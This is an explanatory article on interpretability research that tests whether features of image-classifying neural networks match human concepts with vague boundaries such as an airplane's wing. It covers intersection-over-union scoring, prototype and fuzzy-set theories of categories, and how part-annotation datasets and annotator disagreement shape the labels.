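# Matching Human Visual Concepts with Blurred Boundaries to the Features of Deep Neural Networks

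## Concepts, features and what it means to match them

People describe images with words such as "wing", "striped" and "airplane", while a deep neural network that classifies images computes with large arrays of numbers, almost none of which have names. One branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, tries to work out which of these numbers, if any, correspond to categories that people use.

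A person describing a photograph of an airliner on a runway will mention the wings, the engines, the tail and perhaps the row of windows. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to tell 70 families of aircraft apart. Near the end of that network, the same photograph has become a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 768 numbers at each, or 37,632 in total. The training photographs came with family names such as "Boeing 747" or "Dash 8", but no outlines of the wings. Some of the 37,632 numbers may well rise whenever a wing is in view, but someone has to test for this because the numbers aren't labelled with what they respond to.

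### From pixels to activations

A network consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. To set the weights, a training algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that should reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

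In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its input from a small neighbourhood, and the same set of weights is applied across the whole picture. The outputs of one set of weights form a channel, with one number for each position. A *unit* is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel. Its *activation map* is the grid of values it takes across a single image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write a_u(x, p) for the activation of unit u on image x at position p. If a unit responded to wings, its map would have high values over the wings and low ones over sky and tarmac. Sharma's network yields 768 such maps per photograph, each only seven squares wide, so a wingtip and the sky behind it can easily share a square.

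Units are not the only candidates. At any one position the 768 activations form a vector, and a *direction* is a weighted combination of its entries. Suppose two units have activations 2 and 3 at some position, and a direction gives them the weights 0.8 and 0.6. Its value there is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4. The same sum at every position gives the direction an activation map of its own, and a single unit is just the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes a whole activation vector x in this way:

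x ≃ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant vector, the d_i are directions, and f_i(x) is the amount of direction i in x. Gorton obtained the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of them and uses only a few at a time. A *feature* is any scalar quantity computed inside the network that may carry meaning, whether it comes from a unit, a direction or a dictionary entry. Usage varies, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for all of these.

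*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can do without sliding filters. Its vision transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is called the *patch token*, and it keeps that name as each layer changes it. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, from which the network computes its final answer.

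Every layer of a vision transformer also mixes information among all the tokens, so a token that began as a piece of an airplane's wing may, some layers later, hold information about the tail or the runway. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a difficulty because nearly all methods for locating a concept within an image assume that a neuron's position in the layer corresponds to a position in the image.

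*DINOv2* (2023) reports an experiment with a vision transformer trained without labels. It computed the distances between patch tokens from two different images and paired tokens with small distances between them. This matched the wing of a plane with the wing of a bird, although the model had not been trained to divide objects into parts. The evidence is a handful of illustrated pairs, so it shows that tokens can contain wing-like information, but not how reliably they do. What the matched tokens had in common was also broader than "airplane wing", which hints at a difficulty in naming features.

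### Masks and overlap

To compare a feature with a concept, researchers need images that a person or a program has labeled for that concept. They show a collection of these images, called a *probe dataset*, to a trained network to find out which features respond, without changing the network's weights. A label may apply to a whole image ("contains a wing") or take the form of a *mask*, the set of pixels marked as belonging to the wing.

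A feature can have a mask too. To make it, researchers enlarge the feature's coarse activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels where the value exceeds a threshold. *Network Dissection* (2017), which established this comparison, set each unit's threshold so that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations, over all images and positions, exceeded it. Bau and colleagues later used 1 percent.

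*Intersection over union* (IoU) then measures how well the two masks agree. It is the area they share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a photograph divided into 100 squares, an annotator marks 12 as wing, the feature exceeds its threshold on 10, and 6 squares are in both masks. The masks together cover 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 squares, so the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. The 84 squares outside both masks do not count. This matters a lot for small objects, because a feature that never exceeded its threshold would agree with the annotator on 88 of the 100 squares but still score 0. The score also depends on where the annotator draws the wing's boundary. If the annotator had extended the wing into the fuselage by two squares that the feature already covered, the IoU would have been 8/16, or 0.5, without any change in the network.

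In practice, researchers pool the areas over the whole probe dataset, and the scores are often low. Bau and colleagues studied a convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and found that its unit 150 matched airplane masks with an IoU of only 9.0 percent. Yet a cut-off on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. The unit's activation therefore indicates fairly well whether a picture contains an airplane, even though it outlines the airplane poorly.

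The threshold itself may cause part of the gap. If airplanes filled 3 percent of all pixels, a mask fixed at 1 percent of pixels could score at most one third, even if every pixel in it fell on an airplane.

### Three tasks, and a person in each

Matching involves specifying the concept, finding candidate features, and deciding which of them correspond to it. Lee and colleagues distinguish supervised methods, which start from a given concept and search the network for it, from unsupervised methods, which extract features first and then interpret them. Both require all three steps, but in a different order.

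In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, a definition that "wing" easily meets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not people can understand it. Under that definition, a network may contain many concepts that nobody has a word for, and matching concerns only those that people can name.

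Somebody still has to turn a definition into data by collecting examples or drawing masks, and a vague concept like "wing" has no sharp line where it stops applying. Oikarinen and colleagues describe one way to record disagreement, which is to label each image with the fraction of human raters who found the concept in it. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network trained to mark regions of an image, to draw the masks for 1,825 concepts. This saves labour, but the list of concepts still came from outside the network under study.

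The search for candidate features also depends on choices, though it looks more mechanical. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 dictionary entries on the last stage of the classifier, ranked the entries by their average activation on the 50 image patches where each was strongest, inspected the top 100, and chose eight by eye for further tests. A different layer or ranking would have produced different candidates. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the layer whose units matched the most object parts came two layers before the one whose units matched the most whole objects, so someone looking for wings might do better in that earlier layer than in the last one.

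The decision itself has a compact formal statement. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as a search through a set C of concepts for the one most similar to the feature's activations:

c* = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c)

IoU is one possible similarity measure, and it works on whole images as well as on pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "pet" scores an IoU of 1. "Dog" is too narrow and scores 0.67, and "animal" is too broad and scores 0.5.

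Here the right answer was on the list, but a search of this kind returns a winner even when nothing on the list fits, so it also needs a minimum score. Bau and colleagues left out matches below 4 percent. Freiesleben objects that the same cut-off in the earlier *Network Dissection* is surprisingly low and unexplained. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, makes the more basic point that the best hypothesis from a limited set need not be true. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from the labelled data.

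Even with a longer list, a match can be ambiguous. As Räz also argues, one region of an image usually has several meanings, and where people see a plane the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". If the two descriptions cover the same pixels in every probe image, no overlap score can distinguish them. A person has to notice the second description and test it with an image of a shiny tube that is not a plane.

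*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) divides naming a neuron into three stages: select the images on which its response is consistently strong, generate candidate concepts from them, then check those candidates. A program can run these stages, but human readers will still interpret the resulting names through their own understanding of words such as "wing".

### What a match has to show

A high similarity score establishes only a correlation. Before saying that part of a model represents a concept, Freiesleben requires the part to meet two conditions. Under *coactivation*, the part activates when the network receives instances of the concept. Under *functional role*, removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds and if, without it, the network fails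 at sums it could do before. He allows that most representation is approximate.

Taken literally, the coactivation condition is weak, because a unit active on every image would satisfy it for "wing". *Understanding AI from the Inside* avoids this problem with a similar pair of requirements. A neuron for "blue", for example, must be strongly active on the concept and near zero otherwise, and manipulating it must shift the model's outputs towards or away from blue-related concepts.

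Sharma's aircraft network shows how much the two conditions can differ. One of the eight chosen features, number 3892, responded mainly to "wing and engine-adjacent regions", and all of its 50 strongest patches came from Boeing 747s. When Sharma blurred the area around each of those patches, the network's raw score for the correct family fell by 4.6 on average. Its prediction changed in 22 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when Sharma blurred a random area, so the region mattered. When Sharma instead left the images unchanged and set the feature to zero at all 49 positions, the score fell by about 0.24, the largest drop among the eight features, and no predictions changed.

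Feature 3892 may still have a role. A blur damages every feature that draws on those pixels, while zeroing removes just one, and Sharma suggests that the evidence for a 747 is spread over several features and places. Bau and colleagues found something similar in their scene classifier. When they removed the 20 units most important for "ski resort", accuracy on that class dropped from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all classes barely changed. This shows that small groups of units can be decisive, but not that such a group represents any single concept, because they chose the units for their effect on a class of scene, and the units detected several things, including snow and trees.

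"Wing" raises a further difficulty that does not arise in Freiesleben's addition example. A network that adds outputs sums, so a loss of addition is easy to see. An aircraft classifier outputs only the names of aircraft families, with no output for "wing". To test whether a feature plays the role of that concept, researchers must first decide what the network would do worse if it could no longer detect wings. It might, for example, confuse two families that differ mainly in their wings.

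These distinctions matter because people act on the names. Suppose a tool reports, based on feature 3892, that the network recognised a 747 "by its wing". An engineer would then expect the same feature to be strong on an Airbus wing, and might trust the network on a photograph in which the engines are hidden. Sharma's patches support neither expectation, since the strongest ones are all from 747s and include the area around the engines. Freiesleben notes that some methods already give end-users explanations that assume units represent human concepts. He writes, "Faulty assumptions will lead to faulty explanations", and a user who sees only the word "wing" cannot tell that the explanation is faulty.

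## Why the wing of an airplane is hard to define

Before we can check whether a feature matches "wing", we have to decide what the word covers. People easily recognize the wing of a parked airliner, but most would struggle to draw its outline. The word is vague and ambiguous, it is unclear which attached parts count as part of the wing, and how people use the word depends on their purpose. These four difficulties are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

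A concept is *vague* when no sharp line separates the cases where it applies from those where it does not. The concept of an airliner's wing is vague at the wing root, where the wing meets the fuselage, the body that holds the cabin. *Wing Shapes and Nomenclature*, a university textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle, explains that a wing usually needs a thicker cross-section and a larger chord (the distance from its front edge to its back edge) near the fuselage than at the tip because the loads are highest there. Designers also cover the junction with a curved fairing to reduce drag. The skin turns from nearly vertical to nearly horizontal without a corner, so no exact line marks where the fuselage ends and the wing begins.

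The difficulty of saying where the wing begins is an example of the sorites paradox. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) illustrates the paradox with height. If a man of 1 metre is not tall, then neither is a man of 1.0001 metres, and enough steps of this kind lead to the conclusion that no man is tall. In the same way, if one point on the airplane's skin is fuselage, so is the point a millimetre further out, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that the wing tip is fuselage too. Better measurement won't solve the problem, because it doesn't come from a lack of measurements.

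*Ambiguity* means that one word has several meanings, each of which may be sharply defined. "Wing" can mean part of a bird or part of a hospital, and an architect can point to the exact wall where a hospital's east wing begins. Saying which sense is meant removes the ambiguity, but some senses are closely related. A bird's wing and an airplane's wing both produce lift, and the *DINOv2* experiment matched image patches from one with patches from the other, so anyone who includes "wing" in a list of concepts has to decide whether it covers birds' wings. Even within aviation, passengers say that an airliner has two wings, while engineers often treat left and right together as a single wing with one span and one area.

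The question of *inclusion* is whether to count a part with a clear outline as part of the wing. Flaps slide out of the back edge of the wing for landing, winglets turn up at the tips, and pylons hold the engines. Engineering descriptions usually count flaps and other control surfaces as part of the wing. A pylon is more doubtful, since it hangs from the wing but exists to carry an engine. A written rule that includes flaps and winglets but excludes pylons would settle these cases, though it would not settle where the wing ends at its root.

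Finally, what counts as the wing depends on the purpose. Someone ordering paint needs to know the area of the exposed skin, top and bottom. Someone calculating lift also counts an area inside the fuselage. Someone marking wings in photographs can mark only the visible parts. Stating the purpose often settles what to include and can move the vague zone, but it seldom removes it. For example, a painter still has to decide where the wing ends on the fairing that joins it to the fuselage.

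### The engineers' wing

Aeronautical engineers can't leave the matter open, because their formulas need a number for wing area. The aircraft design notes of HAW Hamburg, a German university of applied sciences, count the visible wing plus the part that would lie inside the fuselage if the wing continued through it. The notes then add that the exact size is not really important. In steady cruise, lift L balances weight, so that

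m g = L = ½ ρ v² C_L S_ref

Here m is the airplane's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and S_ref the reference wing area. C_L is the lift coefficient, which expresses how much lift the wing produces for its area. Suppose one engineer sets S_ref at 100 square metres and finds a C_L of 0.5. Another engineer who sets it at 125 square metres for the same airplane will find a C_L of 0.4. S_ref × C_L is 50 square metres in both cases, so the calculated lift is the same. Either definition of the wing area works, as long as the engineers state which one they used when they share their coefficients.

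Manufacturers have used this freedom to choose different reference areas. According to Lissys' *Geometric Specifications*, part of the documentation for an aircraft analysis program, Airbus, Douglas and Boeing all differed, and even departments of one company could use different ones. Douglas used a plain trapezoid. In the 747 era, Boeing switched to the "Wimpress" definition, which also counts the extensions that many wings have near the root. When early 737s received a larger wing, Boeing seems to have kept the old area for aerodynamic reference. The documentation calls confusion over wing areas "an established tradition in Aeronautics". The differences can be large. In *Wing area (exposed, reference, gross) vs CL & Cl*, an anonymous poster on a pilots' forum puts the gap between the gross and exposed areas of a Boeing 787 at 25 percent. The post is weak evidence for the exact figure, but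 a large gap is plausible because the fuselage covers the stretch where the wing would be widest.

Engineers can safely define wing area by convention because the lift coefficient changes to compensate. This does not work for matching concepts to features, because intersection over union has no term that compensates when an annotator draws the boundary differently.

Even the convention depends on the airplane being a tube with wings attached. In a blended wing body, the passengers or cargo sit inside a broad centre section that also produces lift and merges smoothly into the outer wings. There is no fuselage side where the exposed wing could stop, and no tube for the wing's edges to cross. An engineer can take the whole outline seen from above as the reference area, and the lift formula still works, but the cabin then counts as wing. Someone labelling a photograph might also mark the whole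 outline as wing, or might mark only the thin outer panels. The vague zone, which on an ordinary airliner is a strip of fairing, may here take up a good part of the span, and the question of where the fuselage ends may have no answer.

### Definitions, family resemblance and prototypes

The traditional way to clarify an unclear word is to define it by necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything in the category meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all is in the category. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early psychology held firmly to this view of categories. In experiments from the 1950s onwards, people had to discover rules of this form, such as "all red triangles".

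Everyday categories rarely have exact definitions. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, tries defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks", then gives the counterexample of a dog that lost her bark with age. A wing could similarly be defined as "a surface on the side of a fuselage whose main purpose is to produce lift". But a flying wing has no fuselage, so the condition is not necessary. It may not be sufficient either, because some aircraft have a small lifting surface near the nose that many people would hesitate to call a wing. Each revision of the definition runs into another exception. Even a flawless definition would only determine whether an object is a wing, not which points on the airplane's skin belong to it.

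Researchers can avoid this problem by defining a wing by example. Freiesleben distinguishes an intensional definition, which gives the properties a thing must have, from an extensional one, which lists the things themselves, as one could define "metro" by pointing to every metro system. A probe dataset partially defines "wing" in the extensional sense, as whatever the masks cover in its pictures. Researchers can then work without stating any conditions, but the examples don't determine what counts as the wing of an airplane unlike any of them. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for the concept "concept", and relies on family resemblances instead.

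The phrase "family resemblance" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what board games, card games and ball games have in common. He found no single feature that they all share, only overlapping similarities like those among relatives, where two may share a nose and another two a way of walking. "Wing" works similarly. An airliner's wing is rigid and fixed, a hang-glider's is made of fabric, and a helicopter's rotor, which engineers also call a rotary wing, spins.

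The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found a way to measure this. In 1975, she and Mervis asked people to list the attributes of members of various categories, using members that had already been rated on how good an example they were. Members tended to be rated higher if their attributes were common in the rest of the category, and lower if they shared attributes with contrasting categories. Familiarity could explain these correlations, so the experiments with artificial categories matter most. *Nature of Categories* recounts that people learned items with common features sooner and rated them as more typical, even though they had never encountered any of the items before.

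The resulting theory holds that a concept centres on a *prototype*, an average or idealised member, and that things belong to the category if they are similar enough to it. Hampton describes the prototype as the centre of a cluster, where people agree about the centre but may disagree about the edge. The theory does not fit every concept. "Prime number" and "grandmother" have good definitions, and a grandmother who neither knits nor bakes is still a grandmother. "Wing" seems much more like "furniture" than like "prime number".

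### Cups, bowls and bookends

In 1973, the linguist William Labov studied the edge of a category by asking people to name drawings of vessels. Some were plainly cups, some were plainly bowls, and others had shapes in between. As *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) reports, people named the typical drawings consistently but disagreed widely about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Labov also asked them to imagine the vessels in use. They were more likely to call the same drawing a bowl when they imagined it holding mashed potatoes, so the name depended partly on the object's purpose, as it does for the wing.

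People disagree about borderline items, and fixed boundaries that differ from person to person can't fully explain this, because people also contradict themselves. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 Princeton students judge 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", twice, some weeks apart. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. Nearly all the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own earlier answers. *Nature of Categories* puts such changes at up to 22 percent for borderline items.

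Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, took the published data apart item by item. Of 482 items in 17 categories, 324 fell into a borderline region in which between 5 and 95 percent of answers were "yes". (The proportion reflects which items the experimenters chose and says little about language in general.) If similarity to a prototype governs membership, the share of "yes" answers should climb steadily with typicality, and for the most part it did. After a correction for differences between categories, the fitted curve was

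z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where z converts to a probability through the cumulative normal distribution, the familiar S-shaped curve. The formula predicts about 12 percent "yes" for an item with a corrected typicality of 3, 48 percent at 5 and 86 percent at 7. It accounted for some 86 percent of the variation between items.

People judged whales, porpoises and seals to be fish less often than their typicality predicted, and judged tomatoes to be fruit more often. Hampton traced many such exceptions to a gap between how a thing looks and what people believe it to be, and a photograph shows only how it looks.

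In all of these experiments, people judged whole items by name or from a drawing. None tested how people judge parts of a single object, such as whether a spot on the fairing belongs to the wing. People would probably behave similarly, agreeing about the middle of the wing and wavering at the root, but this is an extrapolation, and how annotators' masks actually differ has to be checked in the data.

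### Membership as a number

If membership in a concept fades gradually, it can be measured as a degree between 0 and 1, called *graded membership*. This differs from typicality. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds, with a membership of 1. Some critics of prototype theory inferred that typicality and membership must come from different mental processes. Hampton replied in 2007 that a single underlying similarity can produce both. In his account, typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership rises only around a threshold and then levels off.

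The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh gave graded membership its standard form in 1965. An ordinary set divides all cases into members and non-members. A *fuzzy set* is a function

c : Z → [0, 1]

which assigns every case z in the collection Z a degree c(z), with 0 for clear non-members and 1 for clear members.

For the wing, let x be the distance in metres from the centreline of an imaginary airliner. The fuselage side is at 2 metres, the fairing ends at 3 and the wing tip is at 17. A simple membership function for the right wing is then

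c(x) = 0 for x below 2
c(x) = x − 2 for x between 2 and 3
c(x) = 1 for x between 3 and 17
c(x) = 0 for x above 17

A point on the fairing at 2.6 metres belongs to the wing to degree 0.6. Zadeh also proposed operations for hedges, words that strengthen or weaken a claim. As Misra and Rayz explain, squaring the membership function models "very", and taking its square root models "slightly" or "almost". People don't say "very wing" in English, but "definitely wing" would presumably behave the same way.

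| Distance from centreline | "wing" | "definitely wing" (squared) | "almost wing" (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 m | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2.8 m | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 3.0 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The definition of a fuzzy set allows absurd membership functions, such as one that jumps up and down every ten centimetres. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors offers a restriction. He represents concepts as regions in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or shape, and holds that these regions should be convex, so that anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. Labov's vessels fit this well, since a vessel whose width is between those of two otherwise identical cups should also be a cup. Gärdenfors bases the claim on experiments, including evidence on how people divide up colours, and on the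 fact that convex regions are easier to learn.

Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, combine the two ideas. They take over a definition by Tull under which a fuzzy concept has to be *log-concave*. For any two points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1,

c(p z + (1 − p) z′) ≥ c(z)^p × c(z′)^(1 − p)

The membership of a point between two others must be at least a weighted geometric mean of theirs, so it cannot be lower than both. The function for the right wing meets this condition. For example, membership is 0.2 at 2.2 metres and 1 at 3 metres. At the midpoint it is 0.6, which is above the required minimum of √(0.2 × 1), or about 0.45.

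If we extend the line from one wing tip to the other and let c cover both wings, the condition fails. Membership is 1 ten metres out on either side, but 0 at the midpoint, which is the centre of the cabin. The condition holds for each wing separately, and it would also hold for the engineers' reference wing, which continues through the fuselage. A position on an airplane is not a quality like hue, and Gärdenfors did not propose convexity for the outlines of objects, but the failure is a reason to check the formalism before applying it to image masks.

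For their own model, Shaikh and colleagues use only bell-shaped functions. In one dimension these have the form

c(z) = exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²)

with a peak of 1 at the centre μ and a width set by σ. They are convenient for training a network, and the peak makes a natural prototype. As an outline of a wing they would do badly. With the centre at 10 metres and a σ of 3, a point 3 metres out, which everybody would call wing, has a membership of only 0.07. A curve with a single peak suits the question of how well something exemplifies a concept better than the question of how far an object extends. Hampton has a more general complaint, that spaces bring structural properties with them that constrain prototypes more than necessary.

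### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Nothing about the airplane determines that the point at 2.6 metres belongs to the wing to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7. Worse, the membership function, which was meant to remove a sharp boundary, introduces two new ones, at 2 and 3 metres, where the borderline zone starts and ends. Misra and Rayz note that experts usually set membership functions by hand, and that this is among the hardest tasks in building a fuzzy expert system.

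Degrees of membership can be measured instead of invented. Hampton uses the share of people who say "yes", so if 18 of 30 people say a point is part of the wing, its degree is 0.6. With so few people the standard error is about 0.09, so the second decimal isn't reliable, but the first is now based on data. However, the share measures agreement between people, and thirty people who each had a sharp boundary in a different place would also produce a smooth curve. McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session makes that explanation less likely, although a person might still have a sharp boundary that moves from one day to the next.

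The two new boundaries are easier to deal with. Hampton's S-shaped curve approaches 0 and 1 without a jump or a corner, so there is no point at which the borderline zone begins. But he adds that membership should probably be able to reach 0 and 1, which partly removes this advantage.

Another option is to rely only on the order of the degrees. Squaring the wing function changes every value between 0 and 1, but the point at 2.8 metres remains more of a wing than the point at 2.5. The objection therefore doesn't affect conclusions that need only this ranking, though it still applies to those that combine degrees. Under Zadeh's usual rules, "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two degrees. The point at 2.5 metres is then "wing and not wing" to degree 0.5, whereas many people would say this is simply false. Hampton concludes that logics of this kind have been of little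 value as accounts of how people reason with vague concepts.

The remaining option is to do what engineers do, which is to choose a function, publish it and test how much the results depend on it. If the outline has to end where membership is 0.5, the plain function puts the end of the wing at 2.5 metres, the squared one at 2.71 and the square root at 2.25. These positions are within half a metre of each other, and the wing extends 15 metres from the fuselage. The choice of function will hardly matter for a feature that responds to the whole wing. If a feature responds to the area where wing, fairing and fuselage meet, though, the choice could determine whether it counts as a wing detector.

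## How a concept is turned into labelled data

Researchers must link a definition of "wing", whether sharp or graded, to images before they can use it in a computation. They do this by drawing masks, collecting example images, or giving a phrase to a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. The method they choose affects how much of the concept's boundary they decide themselves.

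A mask is the most specific kind of label, because it assigns every pixel of a photograph either to the wing or to everything else. This fixes both what to include and where the wing ends, but only for that photograph. The annotator has to decide again for the next one, and only a written rule or the annotator's habits will keep the decisions consistent. A mask also doesn't record doubt. If the annotator hesitated over the fairing before including it, its pixels still have the same value as those in the middle of the wing.

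Example images define a concept less precisely. Collecting 100 photographs with airplane wings and 100 without doesn't set a boundary for "wing", because the labels fit any property that separates the two sets. "Engine" or "airplane" may fit them just as well. A box around an example shows where the object is, but not how far to generalise from it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines everything in a picture that matches a short noun phrase, an example box, or both. In the paper's example, a box around a dog could mean all dogs, or only dogs of that colour or breed. On the paper's own benchmark, the model did worse with a box alone than with a phrase alone.

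Specifying a concept with a phrase takes the least work, since a model given "airplane wing" can produce masks for any number of photographs. The phrase also excludes the wings of birds and hospitals. But where the masks end depends on the model's training data, which the researcher may never have looked at. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame, and a wing mask may likewise include or leave out the fairing. The model may also handle the phrase badly, as SAM 3 does with specialised concepts such as aircraft types unless someone trains it further.

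### The wing in the part datasets

Many of the wing masks used in matching come from two older collections, Pascal-Part and ADE20K. Pascal-Part began with *Detect What You Can* (2014), which needed masks for the body parts of six kinds of animal, and the full collection covers 20 kinds of object. ADE20K is a set of 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) explains that a single expert outlined the objects and many of their parts, adding names to the list as new things turned up. *OV-PARTS* (2023) later selected 234 of ADE20K's part classes for a benchmark. A third collection, *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021), covers 158 classes, most of them animals.

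| Dataset | Parts of an airplane |
|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | body, stern, left wing, right wing, tail, engine, wheel |
| ADE20K (*OV-PARTS* selection) | door, fuselage, landing gear, propeller, stabilizer, turbine engine, wing |
| PartImageNet | head, body, wing, engine, tail |

All three lists include the wing, but none has an entry for the fairing, the flaps or the pylons. An annotator has to add these surfaces to a neighbouring part or leave them out, and the lists contain no rule for this choice.

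Newer datasets have stricter rules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, extended part masks to all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. They took each object's parts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and if Wikidata didn't list them, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. An object's part masks must cover all of it without overlapping. On an airliner, this rule forces each pixel of the fairing into either the wing or the body, so the masks give the concept a sharp boundary that it doesn't have.

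The rule has one exception, for parts that lie inside other parts. For example, a ram's horn belongs to its head, so annotators record that relation and let the masks overlap. The older PartImageNet had no label for horns and counted them as head. Recording the relation is also better for flaps, because a researcher can then include or exclude them without redrawing the masks. It doesn't help with the wing root, because the problem there isn't a missing label.

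*Network Dissection* combined ADE20K, Pascal-Part and three other collections into a probe dataset called Broden, in which every class corresponds to one English word. It merged synonyms, except for 29 overly general ones such as "machine" for "car", and dropped position words such as "left" and "top". A region that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" therefore counts in Broden as both "cat" and "leg", and it also has a colour label. Broden includes only labels with at least 10 images.

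| Category | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

These rules merge Pascal-Part's left and right wings into one class, which hardly matters for most purposes. But they also merge bird wings with airplane wings, because English uses the same word for both. A feature that responds only to airplane wings will then miss every bird wing in the class, and its score will understate how well it detects airplane wings.

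Missing masks cause a similar error. Zhou and colleagues labelled parts exhaustively in their 2,000 validation images but not in the 20,210 training images, and *OV-PARTS* notes that only some of the objects have part masks. *Network Dissection* reduces this error by scoring part concepts only on images with at least one labelled part. However, if a photograph shows a truck with labelled wheels beside an airplane with an unlabelled wing, a feature that correctly responds to the wing still gets a lower score.

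### How far annotators agree

To find out how consistent their labels were, Zhou and colleagues asked their annotator to label 61 of the images again after six months. On average, 82.4 percent of the pixels received the same label. Another 5.7 percent differed because the annotator drew the outline differently, 6.0 percent because the annotator chose another name, such as "truck" instead of "car", and 5.9 percent because an object was missing from one of the two versions. A few images with large naming differences raised these averages. The medians were 4.8, 0.3 and 2.6 percent, so in a typical image most of the differences came from the outlines.

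Two experienced outside annotators differed from the expert much more. On the 20 images they labelled, they disagreed with the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels. For the better of the two, outlines differed on only 7.9 percent of the pixels, and most of the remaining disagreement came from objects that the annotator had not labelled. These figures are weak evidence of how well people agree on a part such as a wing, because they describe whole scenes and parts take up only about 10 percent of the pixels in ADE20K.

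A high share of matching pixels can also go with a much lower IoU. Suppose that Anna and Ben each outline the right wing of an airliner in a photograph of 100,000 pixels. They agree on 8,000 wing pixels. Anna also includes the fairing, which takes up 1,000 pixels. Ben leaves out the fairing but includes the pylon and the winglet, which together take up another 1,000. Each mask covers 9,000 pixels, and both masks together cover 10,000, so

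IoU = 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.8

Anna and Ben were both careful, and they gave the same label to 98 percent of the pixels in the photograph. Yet a feature that reproduced Anna's mask perfectly would score only 0.8 against Ben's. If a study uses masks from just one of them, a difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.9 may reflect only whose labelling habits a feature matches. But disagreement of this size can't explain a score as low as the 0.09 that Bau and colleagues found for the airplane unit.

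The same disagreement about a boundary lowers IoU more for a long, thin part such as a wing than for a compact part of equal area. If a wing is 300 pixels long and 30 wide, and a second annotator draws the outline 3 pixels further in on every side, the IoU is (294 × 24) / (300 × 30), or 0.78. For a part measuring 100 by 90 pixels, the same shift would give 0.88.

For object parts, He and colleagues considered it "impossible to make clear annotation rules that can keep all annotators consistent" on boundaries such as the one between head and body. They therefore trained the annotators, checked samples of their work and gave each broad category, such as airplanes or quadrupeds, to one group whose members could consult each other. Li and colleagues went further and had one person annotate all 100 images of a category. Inspectors then checked ten of the images, and if two broke the rules, the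 whole category had to be redone. Their 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours on 91,000 new images, or roughly five minutes per image.

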